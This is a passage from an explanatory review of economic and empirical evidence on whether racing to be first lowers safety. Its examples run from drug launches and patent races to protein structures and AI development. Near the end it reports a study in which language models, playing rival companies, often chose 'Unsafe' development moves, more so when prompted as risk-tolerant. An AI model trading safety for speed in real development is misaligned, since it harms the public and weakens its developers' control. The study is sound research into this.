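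If the risk is below 50 per cent, an untested product is profitable on average, so even cooperating firms would release it at once. These percentages are high because the assumed liability is low. If liability were nine times a period's profit, cooperating firms would have reason to consider waiting once the risk passed 10 per cent.

Each distortion appears only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. The table is also based on the assumption that firms don't rush out of fear of missing out when both would do better by waiting. Without that assumption, rushing is considerably more common.

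The regimes partly support the second view, because a firm that pays for failure becomes less willing to rush as the danger grows. But when there are two firms, setting L = D/(1 + C) is not enough, because it aligns their joint interest with society's but each can still gain by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems, or regulating releases directly where those changes are too difficult.

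Higher liability could also stop the race in the example. In the bottom row, raising it from 100 million to about 126 million would make each firm wait whatever its rival did. But with imperfect tests, the extra liability would keep some worthwhile products off the market.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for safety. It assumes that withdrawing a product ends the damage immediately, which would not be true of every failure. It also assumes that firms choose only when to release a product and cannot spend more to make it safer.

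### Competing on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models that spending directly. One provider trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. When the chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the firm using it loses reputation or pays the penalty.

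Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which lets it expand by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Firms in Loury's race overspend on speed for the same reason.

The formulas show how large the effect can be. Let γ measure how easily customers substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, and let m be the number of firms. A firm's profit is more sensitive to its own costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of:

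(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With four firms and γ = 0.8, the factor is 3. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, and the firms do some of the training themselves, they do √3, or about 1.7, times as much training as would maximize industry profit.

Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. With the same numbers, going from two firms to four lowers each firm's total safety training by about 15 per cent, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. The amount of training that maximizes industry profit may also be too little for the public, because profit doesn't reflect harm to customers that the firms don't pay for.

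The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training makes the model safer for every customer but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The firms might all gain by paying for more training together, but each negotiates separately. Moving some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider wouldn't help, because the provider would charge higher fees. Adding new liability would increase safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents that the liability covers. Otherwise it could reduce training by making the whole business less profitable.

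Tsoy's result is good evidence that rivalry can reward safety when accidents hurt the firms that cause them. It is weaker evidence about races, because nobody in the model gains by releasing first. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

### Hidden faults and harm too large to pay for

A tournament cannot reward safety that the judge cannot see. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that whoever enforces a prize must be able to observe some merit of the invention, even if the measure is imperfect. In 1829, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered a first prize of £500 in a contest for a locomotive. George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket, which reached 46 kilometres an hour. Judges can easily measure speed at a trial, but not how a boiler will hold up after years of use.

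Competition may make hidden faults worse. If engineers can spend a week improving either speed or boiler safety, and only speed wins the contest, a closer contest gives them more reason to neglect the boiler. Sponsors can add a safety test, but only for dangers they already know about.

Liability can address faults that judges couldn't detect before the award, because a court can act after the fault appears. But someone must trace the harm to its cause, and the firm must still exist and be able to pay. If nobody can detect a fault before the award or trace the harm afterwards, neither judging nor liability gives the maker a reason to fix it.

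The limit on what a firm can pay is a more serious problem. Suppose the single firm in the model by Choi and colleagues earns 1 billion dollars a period, consumers gain 3 billion, and an unsafe product would cause 40 billion of harm. The right liability is 40/(1 + 3) = 10 billion. With perfect tests, immediate release would then be best for both the firm and society only if the chance of harm was below 9 per cent.

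If the firm has only 4 billion to lose, it releases at once at any risk below 20 per cent. If the possible harm were 400 billion instead, society would want testing at any risk above 1 per cent, but the firm's limit would still be 20 per cent, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. The argument from liability therefore fails where the harm is greatest. A rival makes the problem worse, and a firm that has spent most of its money on the race has little left for a court to take.

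### Predictions for real industries

If the second view is right, the effect of racing should differ between industries in ways their records can show:

- Where a gatekeeper or an expert buyer examines the product before the maker earns anything, closer races should bring products sooner without making them less reliable. Any corner-cutting should be in things the examiner cannot easily check.
- Where customers discover faults quickly and can switch suppliers, a rushed product should cost its maker sales or force a recall. Makers that expect this should delay a product they know to be faulty, even with a rival close behind.
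- Where most of the harm falls on outsiders or appears years later, makers should neglect safety even without a close rival, and a race should make the neglect worse.

The other two groups test this view better than the third, where both this view and the first predict poor safety. If closer races consistently lowered quality even where examiners could see faults and makers bore the resulting losses, the evidence would favour the view that racing is harmful as a rule.

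## The view that being first is worth less than racers believe

A rival puts pressure on a firm only if losing to it would be costly. In the earlier example of the defective product, six months of testing cost the firm about 14 million dollars, mainly because its rival might take the whole prize of 100 million. If the firm could still earn 70 million by coming second, the same testing would cost it only about 8 million, so it would fix a 10-million-dollar defect that it would leave in if second place earned nothing.

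People who think racers overestimate the prize believe most real contests look more like the second case, because arriving later has its own gains, known as the second-mover advantage. If these gains are large, some of the pressure to skip testing comes from racers overestimating how much they would lose by not being first.

### Racing to be first or waiting to be second

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that when two firms are deciding when to adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption can wipe out the gain from being first. In a made-up example, the firm that releases a product first earns 20 million dollars for each year it has spent refining it, up to 60 million after three years, and the other firm earns 30 million. Each firm does better by releasing just before the other, which pushes the release forward to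 one and a half years, when the first firm also earns only 30 million.

The best time to release first would be at three years. But a firm that expects its rival to release then can release slightly earlier and earn almost 60 million instead of 30 million. The rival can reason the same way, so the release date moves earlier until, at 18 months, going first earns the same 30 million as going second. The product then comes out with half the refinement it would have had at three years.

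Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may wait if releasing first brings little gain. Suppose each firm in the example could earn 45 million by releasing together after four years. A firm would do better to release alone at three years and earn 60 million. But if each year of refinement added only 14 million, releasing first would never earn more than 42 million, so neither firm would gain by releasing before the other. Each would still rush if it expected the other to.

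Copying can reverse the incentive to be first. If the second firm could imitate the product cheaply and earn 70 million, each firm would want the other to go first. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two rivals when the loser may benefit from the winner's discovery by licensing or imitating it. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. The economist Partha Dasgupta drew the same contrast between races and waiting games in 1988.

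A waiting game removes the pressure to skip testing, but it may delay a useful product for years. In the example, the firms have no reason to race or to wait if the follower earns exactly 60 million. Whether firms race or wait therefore depends on how much a follower earns compared with the leader, which varies a great deal between industries.

### What happened to pioneers

Marketing researchers long believed that the first company in a market usually did very well. In a widely used business database, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent. But the database covered only surviving businesses, and 52 per cent of them classified themselves as pioneers.

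Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from periodicals and books, using accounts written as each market developed where possible. They had enough information in 36 categories to compare the first company to sell the product with the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow.

| | First to sell | Early leader |
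|---|---|---|
| Later failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market when Golder and Tellis wrote. People can miss this pattern because they misremember which firm came first. About 30 manufacturers were already selling copying machines when Xerox entered in 1959, though many people think of Xerox as the pioneer.

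The choice of products probably didn't cause the poor results for pioneers. Golder and Tellis deliberately included categories with long-lasting leaders and others with famous pioneers, which should have made pioneers look better. But the comparison with early leaders is less fair, because a company had to succeed to count as an early leader. Many other late entrants presumably failed, so the table doesn't show that a company would do better by waiting.

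Market share is also an imperfect measure of profit. In the post-war markets, the typical pioneer led for five years and may have earned a good return before losing its lead. So even a company that expects to be overtaken may have reason to hurry.

Across 36 product categories, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had lower market shares and higher failure rates where later technology was much better. In the 12 categories with data on what consumers valued, pioneers did worse where quality mattered more. Releasing a rough product early seems least rewarding in those markets.

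### Order of entry in drug classes

Drugs provide a better test because companies cannot simply choose when to enter the market. They must first find a suitable molecule and get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The best-known case of a follower overtaking a pioneer is the ulcer drug Zantac. Berndt, Bui and colleagues (1996) studied it in *The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition*, using monthly data on sales, prices and marketing.

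SmithKline introduced Tagamet in the United States in 1977. The drug reduced stomach acid production, which let many patients avoid surgery. SmithKline's patent covered its own molecule but not different molecules that worked the same way. Glaxo launched one of them, Zantac, in 1983. Although Zantac initially cost 56 per cent more per day, it overtook Tagamet in January 1988.

Zantac had several advantages over Tagamet. Patients took it twice a day instead of four times, although SmithKline matched this within 18 months. Berndt and colleagues found no significant effect of dosing frequency on market share. Zantac won approval for treating acid reflux in 1986, five years before Tagamet. By 1993, the FDA had received reports of twelve harmful interactions between Tagamet and other drugs but only one for Zantac. Some of this difference may reflect Tagamet's longer time on the market. Glaxo also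 marketed Zantac heavily, using a partner's sales force as well as its own.

Yet the same study found a large first-mover advantage. With price, marketing and quality held equal, each new entrant could expect to sell about 40 per cent less than the one before it. The table compares the market shares this rule alone would produce with the actual shares of drugstore sales in May 1993.

| Drug | US launch | Share predicted from order of entry | Actual share |
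|---|---|---|---|
| Tagamet | 1977 | 46% | 21% |
| Zantac | 1983 | 28% | 55% |
| Pepcid | 1986 | 17% | 15% |
| Axid | 1988 | 10% | 9% |

Zantac won despite being second, but winning was expensive. Each later drug had needed more of sales representatives' time per unit sold than earlier drugs had at the same point after launch. A company deciding whether to delay a release would have to count that extra marketing as part of the cost.

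Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* reports that the cholesterol drug Lipitor, like Zantac, succeeded as a late entrant. It was the fifth drug in its class and arrived nine years after the first, yet it reached twice the peak annual sales of its competitors. But Citeline's *Oncology Market Leaders Maintain Their Upper Hand* reports that later entrants failed to catch the leader in several classes of cancer drug, particularly where the drugs differed little in their clinical effects.

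Consulting firms have compared larger numbers of drugs. When a market has only two drugs, L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* puts their typical shares at 58 per cent for the first and 42 per cent for the second. The second therefore sells 72 per cent as much as the first, close to the 70 per cent assumed in the testing example. With five drugs, the first typically has 30 per cent and the last 14 per cent.

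McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covers 492 launches in 131 drug classes between 1986 and 2012. Ten years after the first launch, the first entrant was on average six percentage points ahead, but it led the market in fewer than half of the classes. The advantage was sizable when the first drug had no competitor for at least three years, but McKinsey calls a lead of a year or less "meaningless".

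That last result matters most for safety, because further testing often delays a launch by months rather than years. It suggests that contest sensitivity in the drug market is low for short delays. But McKinsey included only drugs with annual sales above 100 million dollars and at least one competitor, which leaves out drugs that failed and any whose lead discouraged all rivals. McKinsey also found that the first-mover advantage grew from five percentage points for launches before 2000 to ten for later ones, so companies may have more reason to hurry than they once did.

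### What a patent race is worth

Even patent races, the standard example of a winner-take-all prize, usually leave something for the loser. Because US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, two companies may apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) identified such races by searching more than four million patent office documents for cases in which an examiner had rejected part of an application because another, filed less than 18 months earlier, already described the same invention.

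About a tenth of patents were in races. In 2005, for instance, Cardiac Pacemakers and Pacesetter applied eight months apart for patents on ways of detecting events in the heart. Pacesetter lost the disputed part of its claim but still received a patent on the rest. Two thirds of losers also received a patent. In a 2019 presentation, Thompson and Kuhn contrasted the "Winner Takes All" of theory with the "Winner Takes More" of practice.

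To measure the value of winning a patent race, one study compared companies that filed within six months of each other. Within that window, the order of filing seems to be mostly luck, since the largest patenting companies won about as often as chance would predict. Winners did 14 per cent more related follow-up research than losers. Losers abandoned 33 per cent of their applications, compared with 18 per cent for winners. Losers that continued often had to "invent around" the winner's patent, as Thompson explains in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*.

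Winning one race made no detectable difference to a company's overall profitability or research spending. Large companies take part in many races, and their wins and losses largely cancel out, but a start-up with a single invention has no other races to offset a loss.

The results probably somewhat understate the value of winning. Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-up research by citations in later patents, mainly for pairs in which both sides had received a patent, so they missed losers who gave up, including those who dropped out before filing. Still, a 14 per cent difference in later research is far from the all-or-nothing outcome in Loury's model.

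### How long leads last in AI

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Lawfare, that AI competition has no equivalent of a granted patent or a flag on the Moon. A developer that releases the best model has to release a better one when rivals catch up. Arbel and Tokson mainly discuss competition between the United States and China, but much of their evidence concerns companies.

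According to Arbel and Tokson, the leading laboratories change places in public rankings of AI models every month. These rankings exclude models that companies keep for internal use, but the frequent changes suggest that a developer may gain little time by releasing first.

Rivals can also learn from a release. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but o1 showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may also speed up its competitors.

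A more direct way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation requires access to the leading model, so the leading developer can hinder it by restricting that access, but it then loses some of the sales that made being first attractive.

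Copying also helps keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, close to the best closed ones. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models repeatedly catch up within months. Späth warns that this may not last, because leading companies are trying harder to protect their models.

Customers can also switch. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models have few network effects, meaning that a model doesn't become much more useful to one person because others use it. Many users choose a model for its cost, speed or reliability, not always for its capability. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether any company will develop a lasting advantage, but they see frequent changes in which company leads as a reason not to give up too much for a lead.

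### How a lead in AI could grow

Past leads may be a poor guide to the next one if it strengthens itself. For example, a company with more users sees more of the tasks its models fail at and can train on them, which may attract still more users. Rivals would get some of the improved answers through distillation, but not the record of what customers wanted and where they were dissatisfied.

Switching may also become harder. Golder and Tellis list several reasons why customers might stay with a pioneer, including the cost of changing suppliers and the certainty that the first product works. Somebody who uses a chatbot for occasional questions can switch in a minute, but a business that has connected AI agents to its records, set their permissions and checked their work for a year would have to repeat much of that effort with a new supplier. Once most businesses have done this, being a few months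 late could hurt a developer far more than it does today.

The most serious possibility is that AI speeds up AI research, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would create a lasting lead. They argue that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will limit progress, so competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. They also cite scaling laws, the observed relationships between computing power and model performance. Under these laws, each equal improvement requires several times more computing power. But the laws describe what extra computing power achieves with a given method, and AI researchers might find better methods.

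A follower would not necessarily catch up when its own systems began to improve themselves, either. If two laboratories are on the same path, four months apart, and the amount of research their AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do 26 per cent more than the follower's. If AI shortens the doubling time to two months beyond some level of capability, the leader's AI can do four times as much as the follower's by the time the follower reaches that level. The follower then improves just as quickly, but it stays four months and a factor of four behind until it copies the leader or the leader slows down.

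Whether a temporary lead of that size would become permanent depends on what the leader could do with it. A company might use it to sign long contracts or buy up scarce chips. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory between states would require one side to conquer or permanently disable the other, which they consider reckless and immoral. Späth nevertheless treats the contest between the United States and China as first-past-the-post, because the best models, computing power and talent help determine global dominance. He argues that other countries can obtain good enough AI without coming first.

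Several kinds of data could show whether leads have begun to compound:

- **Time to catch up:** rivals with similar computing power would take longer to match each new leading model, or would stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability widened.
- **Customers:** businesses would stay with a supplier after a rival offered a better model at the same price.
- **Internal models:** the gap between companies' unreleased models would grow faster than the gap between their public ones.

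The frequent changes in public rankings count against a widening gap between released models, but say nothing about customers or unreleased models.

### Why a mistaken belief can still cause a race

A developer may race for a decisive lead even if it thinks one is unlikely. If an ordinary lead is worth 10 million dollars and has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a decisive lead worth 1 billion, the expected value is 59.5 million, of which 50 million comes from the chance of a decisive lead. Evidence that most leads fade would barely change the calculation. Golder and Tellis give a similar explanation for why companies pioneer new markets despite the poor odds of long-term leadership.

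Some competitors do overestimate the value of being first, as scientists do when they overestimate how much being beaten to publication will hurt them. Such beliefs can themselves create a race. Arbel and Tokson explain that when one country invests heavily in AI because it fears losing, its rival may see a threat and invest more. The first country then takes this as evidence that it was right to hurry.

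Correcting one firm's belief about the value of being first may therefore not stop it from rushing. In the example where going first never earned more than 42 million dollars, each firm could earn 45 million if both waited, but only 30 million if it waited and its rival released first. A firm that knew these payoffs would still rush if it expected its rival to.

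## Does competition to be first lower quality? Protein structures and laboratory experiments

The closest thing to a fair test of whether racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In this field, Hill and Stein tested their prediction that scientists rush the most valuable projects.

### Measuring a race between laboratories

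Scientists usually find a protein's shape by growing it into crystals, firing X-rays at them and building a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals produce a sharper pattern, and scientists can get a closer fit by spending more time adjusting the model. Most journals require them to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. The archive keeps each deposit confidential until publication, so a team often learns of a rival only when the rival publishes.

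Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure released for each. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the work. The prediction uses only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the species it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough and explains about 18 per cent of the variation in citations.

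The study counts a protein as part of a race if a second team had already deposited its own version when the first team's came out. Completion time runs from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, so it excludes growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step. The quality score combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data that the scientist had set aside, and the share of the protein chain bent at implausible angles. The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so scientists cannot inflate them.

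Hill and Stein then compared "important" proteins, at the 90th percentile of potential, with "minor" ones, at the 10th. Among ordinary university and industry laboratories, about 6 per cent of minor proteins were in a race, and the rate for important ones was 3.8 percentage points higher. Laboratories finished important proteins about two and a half months sooner than minor ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The quality of the important structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

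A tendency for careless scientists to choose important proteins could explain only part of the gap. Among projects run by the same lead scientist, important proteins still scored about 0.5 standard deviations lower, although the difference in completion time was no longer statistically clear.

### Could important proteins simply be harder?

Large proteins are harder to crystallize and model, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size. Size strongly predicted quality, but adjusting for it reduced the gap between important and minor proteins by only about a tenth.

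Size is only a partial measure of difficulty, so Hill and Stein also used publicly funded structural genomics groups as a comparison. These groups, which set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible, had less to gain from being first because they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories.

| Important proteins compared with minor ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
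|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Racing therefore seems to account for about 0.4 standard deviations. The drop of 0.26 in the genomics groups could reflect hidden difficulty, or some rivalry among scientists who occasionally publish. If it reflects rivalry, the effect of racing would be larger than 0.4.

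Completion times are weaker evidence than the quality scores because they include time spent writing papers as well as refining structures. The genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average, and their work was no worse, but they often wrote no paper. Other laboratories usually had a draft ready before depositing a structure.

The comparison could still mislead if ordinary laboratories are more persistent than the genomics groups. A laboratory pursuing a famous protein may carry on with poor crystals, while a genomics group, which is paid to cover many proteins, can move to an easier one. The important proteins that ordinary laboratories solve would then be harder in ways that size doesn't measure. Journals might also accept rough structures only for important proteins, which would keep rough structures of minor proteins out of the archive. If so, ordinary laboratories' structures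 of minor proteins should be better than the genomics groups', but the two score about the same.

Comparing human proteins with other proteins is another way to test whether competition lowers quality. Human proteins attract more rival researchers, probably because of their medical uses, and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, even though human proteins are slightly simpler on average.

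One result fits Hill and Stein's argument less well. Proteins that were actually in a race had almost the same quality as the rest, differing by only 0.02 standard deviations, although laboratories finished them about five months sooner. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the risk of a rival, and that a recorded race is a poor measure of that risk. This is plausible in such a secretive field, but it means their argument depends on competition that scientists expected, which the archive doesn't record.

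They therefore varied that expectation directly in a survey of 309 structural biologists. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project, while others read that probably nobody was. Those expecting a rival planned to submit a paper after 11 months instead of 17. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was 3.4 per cent lower. A wider survey of scientists, with 8,237 responses across fields from cell biology to social psychology, found broadly similar effects.

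These are stated plans, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted for the wider survey replied. The scientists planned to cut time by a third but checks by only a little. They may have planned to work faster without being much less careful, or they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip more checks.

### The cost of repairing rushed work

A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug around it requires more detail. By one published standard, about 35 per cent of ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough for drug design, and about 45 per cent did not fit the data well enough. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure does not meet these standards.

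Hill and Stein estimated how good each structure would have been if a genomics group had made it. By that benchmark, the best version of each structure eventually deposited closed about 75 per cent of the quality gap that racing had opened between important and minor proteins, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear.

They estimate that these repairs have cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. The low figure is based on 18,963 repeat structures at 80,000 dollars each, and the high figure on 54,816 at 160,000 dollars each. At 120,000 dollars each, which they consider the most reasonable cost, the range is 2.3 to 6.6 billion dollars.

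The high figures include every repeat structure, but only about 20,000 repeats improved on the original. Counting only those gives 1.5 to 3.3 billion dollars, which is easier to defend. Even this may overstate the cost of racing, because better equipment would presumably have led scientists to redo some structures anyway. The estimate also leaves out the harm from waiting for a better structure and the benefit of having a rough one sooner.

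### How much the losers lose

Coming second usually doesn't ruin a project, which makes rushing harder to explain. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) identified 1,611 races in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out. Losers were 2.6 per cent less likely to publish a paper and 20 per cent less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. They received 21 per cent fewer citations than winners, or 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total.

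In 2013, for example, teams at the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures of the same protein complex one week apart. The Irvine structure came out two months before Leiden's, with a paper in *Science*. The Leiden paper appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, the Irvine paper received about 30 per cent more citations.

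The contest was therefore far from winner-take-all, but scientists thought it was much closer. Hill and Stein asked 915 of them what they would expect if they had just submitted a paper.

| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after submission | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 66% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

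These errors compound because the expected loss is the chance of losing to a rival multiplied by the citations lost. Scientists' own estimates imply an expected loss of about 15 per cent of their citations at this stage, while the archive's figures imply about 0.6 per cent.

Some of the fear is better founded than this suggests. The archive's figures cover teams that had already finished their work, and leading journals rarely accepted a paper if a rival had published before its authors submitted it. Losing also hurts some scientists more than others. An obscure laboratory beaten by a well-known one got only 34 per cent of the citations, while a well-known laboratory beaten by an obscure one got 53 per cent. Citations to later work fell by 32 per cent for inexperienced scientists who lost a race and by 13 per cent for their experienced co-authors.

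Even so, modest prizes seem to be enough to make scientists rush, especially when they overestimate the risk of losing out. In the maturation model, the pressure to publish depends on the chance of having a rival and on how much the loser gives up, and scientists overestimate both. This supports the third view, that being first is worth less than racers believe, but it also shows that a race with a small real prize can still lower quality. Correcting these beliefs might weaken the pressure, but neither study tested whether it would slow scientists down.

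### Guessing against a rival

A laboratory experiment can add a rival while keeping the task the same. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) did this with students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 covered tiles and had to guess whether most were yellow or blue. Students could uncover one tile per second before guessing. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one.

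Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played the same grids against the recorded performance of an earlier player. If that player had already guessed correctly, the student neither gained nor lost anything on the grid.

This rule makes hurrying worthwhile. A student who guesses first with 70 per cent accuracy earns 0.4 points on average. Waiting until accuracy reaches 90 per cent would earn 0.8 points without a rival. But if a rival guesses first and is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting would earn only 0.16 points, because the student can score only when the rival is wrong.

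Students who faced a rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. This is good evidence that competition caused the drop, because Tiokhin and Derex had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the main experiment. The students playing alone also had a reason to hurry, since quicker guesses let them reach more grids in 20 minutes. Those with a rival had a fixed number of grids and no time limit, but they still uncovered fewer tiles.

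Competition might also have made people work harder, which could offset the loss. In another version of the game, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that students solved the problems faster when they had a rival, but the result was inconclusive.

The experiment isolates the effect of a rival better than the protein data can, but its stakes were small. Its contest was also harsher than a scientific race, because a student who came second to a correct rival got nothing, whereas scientists who lose a race keep much of the credit.

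### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play rival companies online, in pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a company forward one step, while an Unsafe move took it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end.

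The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they were level. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

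The published payoffs made a little unsafe play tempting. The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe.

| Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move turns a tie into a win and adds little risk, so it is worth making even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. In the terms used for other races, contest sensitivity is extreme, because a player who leads by half a step wins the whole prize.

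Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants did not play Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, possibly because raising the maximum barely changes the gain from one Unsafe move. Their attitude to risk, measured before the game, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later.

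The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. When a player had just played Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had played Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The difference was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The two patterns are also hard to separate, because a player can fall behind only if the rival has played Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

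They recommend reducing competitive pressure on AI developers, but they did not test this in their experiment. Every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, so the results cannot show whether people would play more safely if the prize were smaller, the loser got a share, or there were no rival.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, and people 56 per cent. Individual people differed from each other much more than repeated runs of one model did.

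The models' behavior also depended heavily on their instructions. Describing a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In games with three to five players, unsafe play by two OpenAI models did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

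It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues reported a detailed comprehension test only for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Without similar tests of the seven models in the comparison, their choices are weak evidence of how AI agents would weigh speed against safety in real development work, and even weaker evidence of how the companies that build them would.

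### From repairable errors to irreversible harm

Errors in protein structures are unusually easy to correct. Anyone can look up a structure's quality scores, and another laboratory can redo the work for about $120,000. If nobody could repair a failure, the same amount of rushing would do far more harm than it does in structural biology, and saving two months could never make up for a large enough disaster.

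Competitors might also rush less if a failure were irreversible. A company that expected a failure to destroy it would have a much stronger reason to test than a scientist, who loses little by publishing a rough structure. In the AI game, many people risked losing all their earnings, but they were playing for experimental money and a setback hurt nobody else. These studies show that fear of a rival can lead people to accept lower quality, but not how much safety a company would give up when lives are at stake.

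The protein data also cannot show whether racing lowers quality as a rule, as the first view holds, or whether the effect depends on what the prize rewards and who bears the harm, as the second holds. Journal reviewers did not see the underlying structure data before publication, and a rough structure mostly harmed other scientists. Both views predict poor quality under those conditions.

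## Does approval before sale prevent rushed products? Drug and vaccine races

The FDA reviews new drugs much more strictly than journals review papers. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed its clinical trials, so the first company to finish earns nothing if the FDA rejects its drug. If the second view is right, close races between drug companies should do little damage except in things the FDA can't easily check.

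### Whether drug companies race

Rival companies develop similar drugs at the same time. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development examined 40 classes of drugs (*Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2015). Among later entrants to a class between 2005 and 2011, 90 per cent had begun human trials, or had filed with the FDA to begin them, before the agency approved the first drug in the class. Half of the competing drugs launched within 2.3 years of that approval. The first company to win approval had often started later than its rivals.

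Joseph DiMasi, who directed the analysis, called this a "highly risky competitive race". The figures show that most later entrants were not simply copying a proven success, but they don't establish that competition made companies hurry. Several companies may respond to the same scientific discovery and then work at their own pace.

Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing To Invest?* (1994) looked for that kind of reaction in the internal records of ten large drug companies, which covered individual research programs over more than 17 years. If companies were racing, one might expect a company to spend more on a program when its rivals did. After accounting for new scientific opportunities and other changes that affected all the companies, the study found that rivals' spending was only weakly correlated, and that changes in their spending were not correlated at all.

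They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. The companies seem to have learned from each other, whereas in a winner-take-all race a rival's success should leave less to discover.

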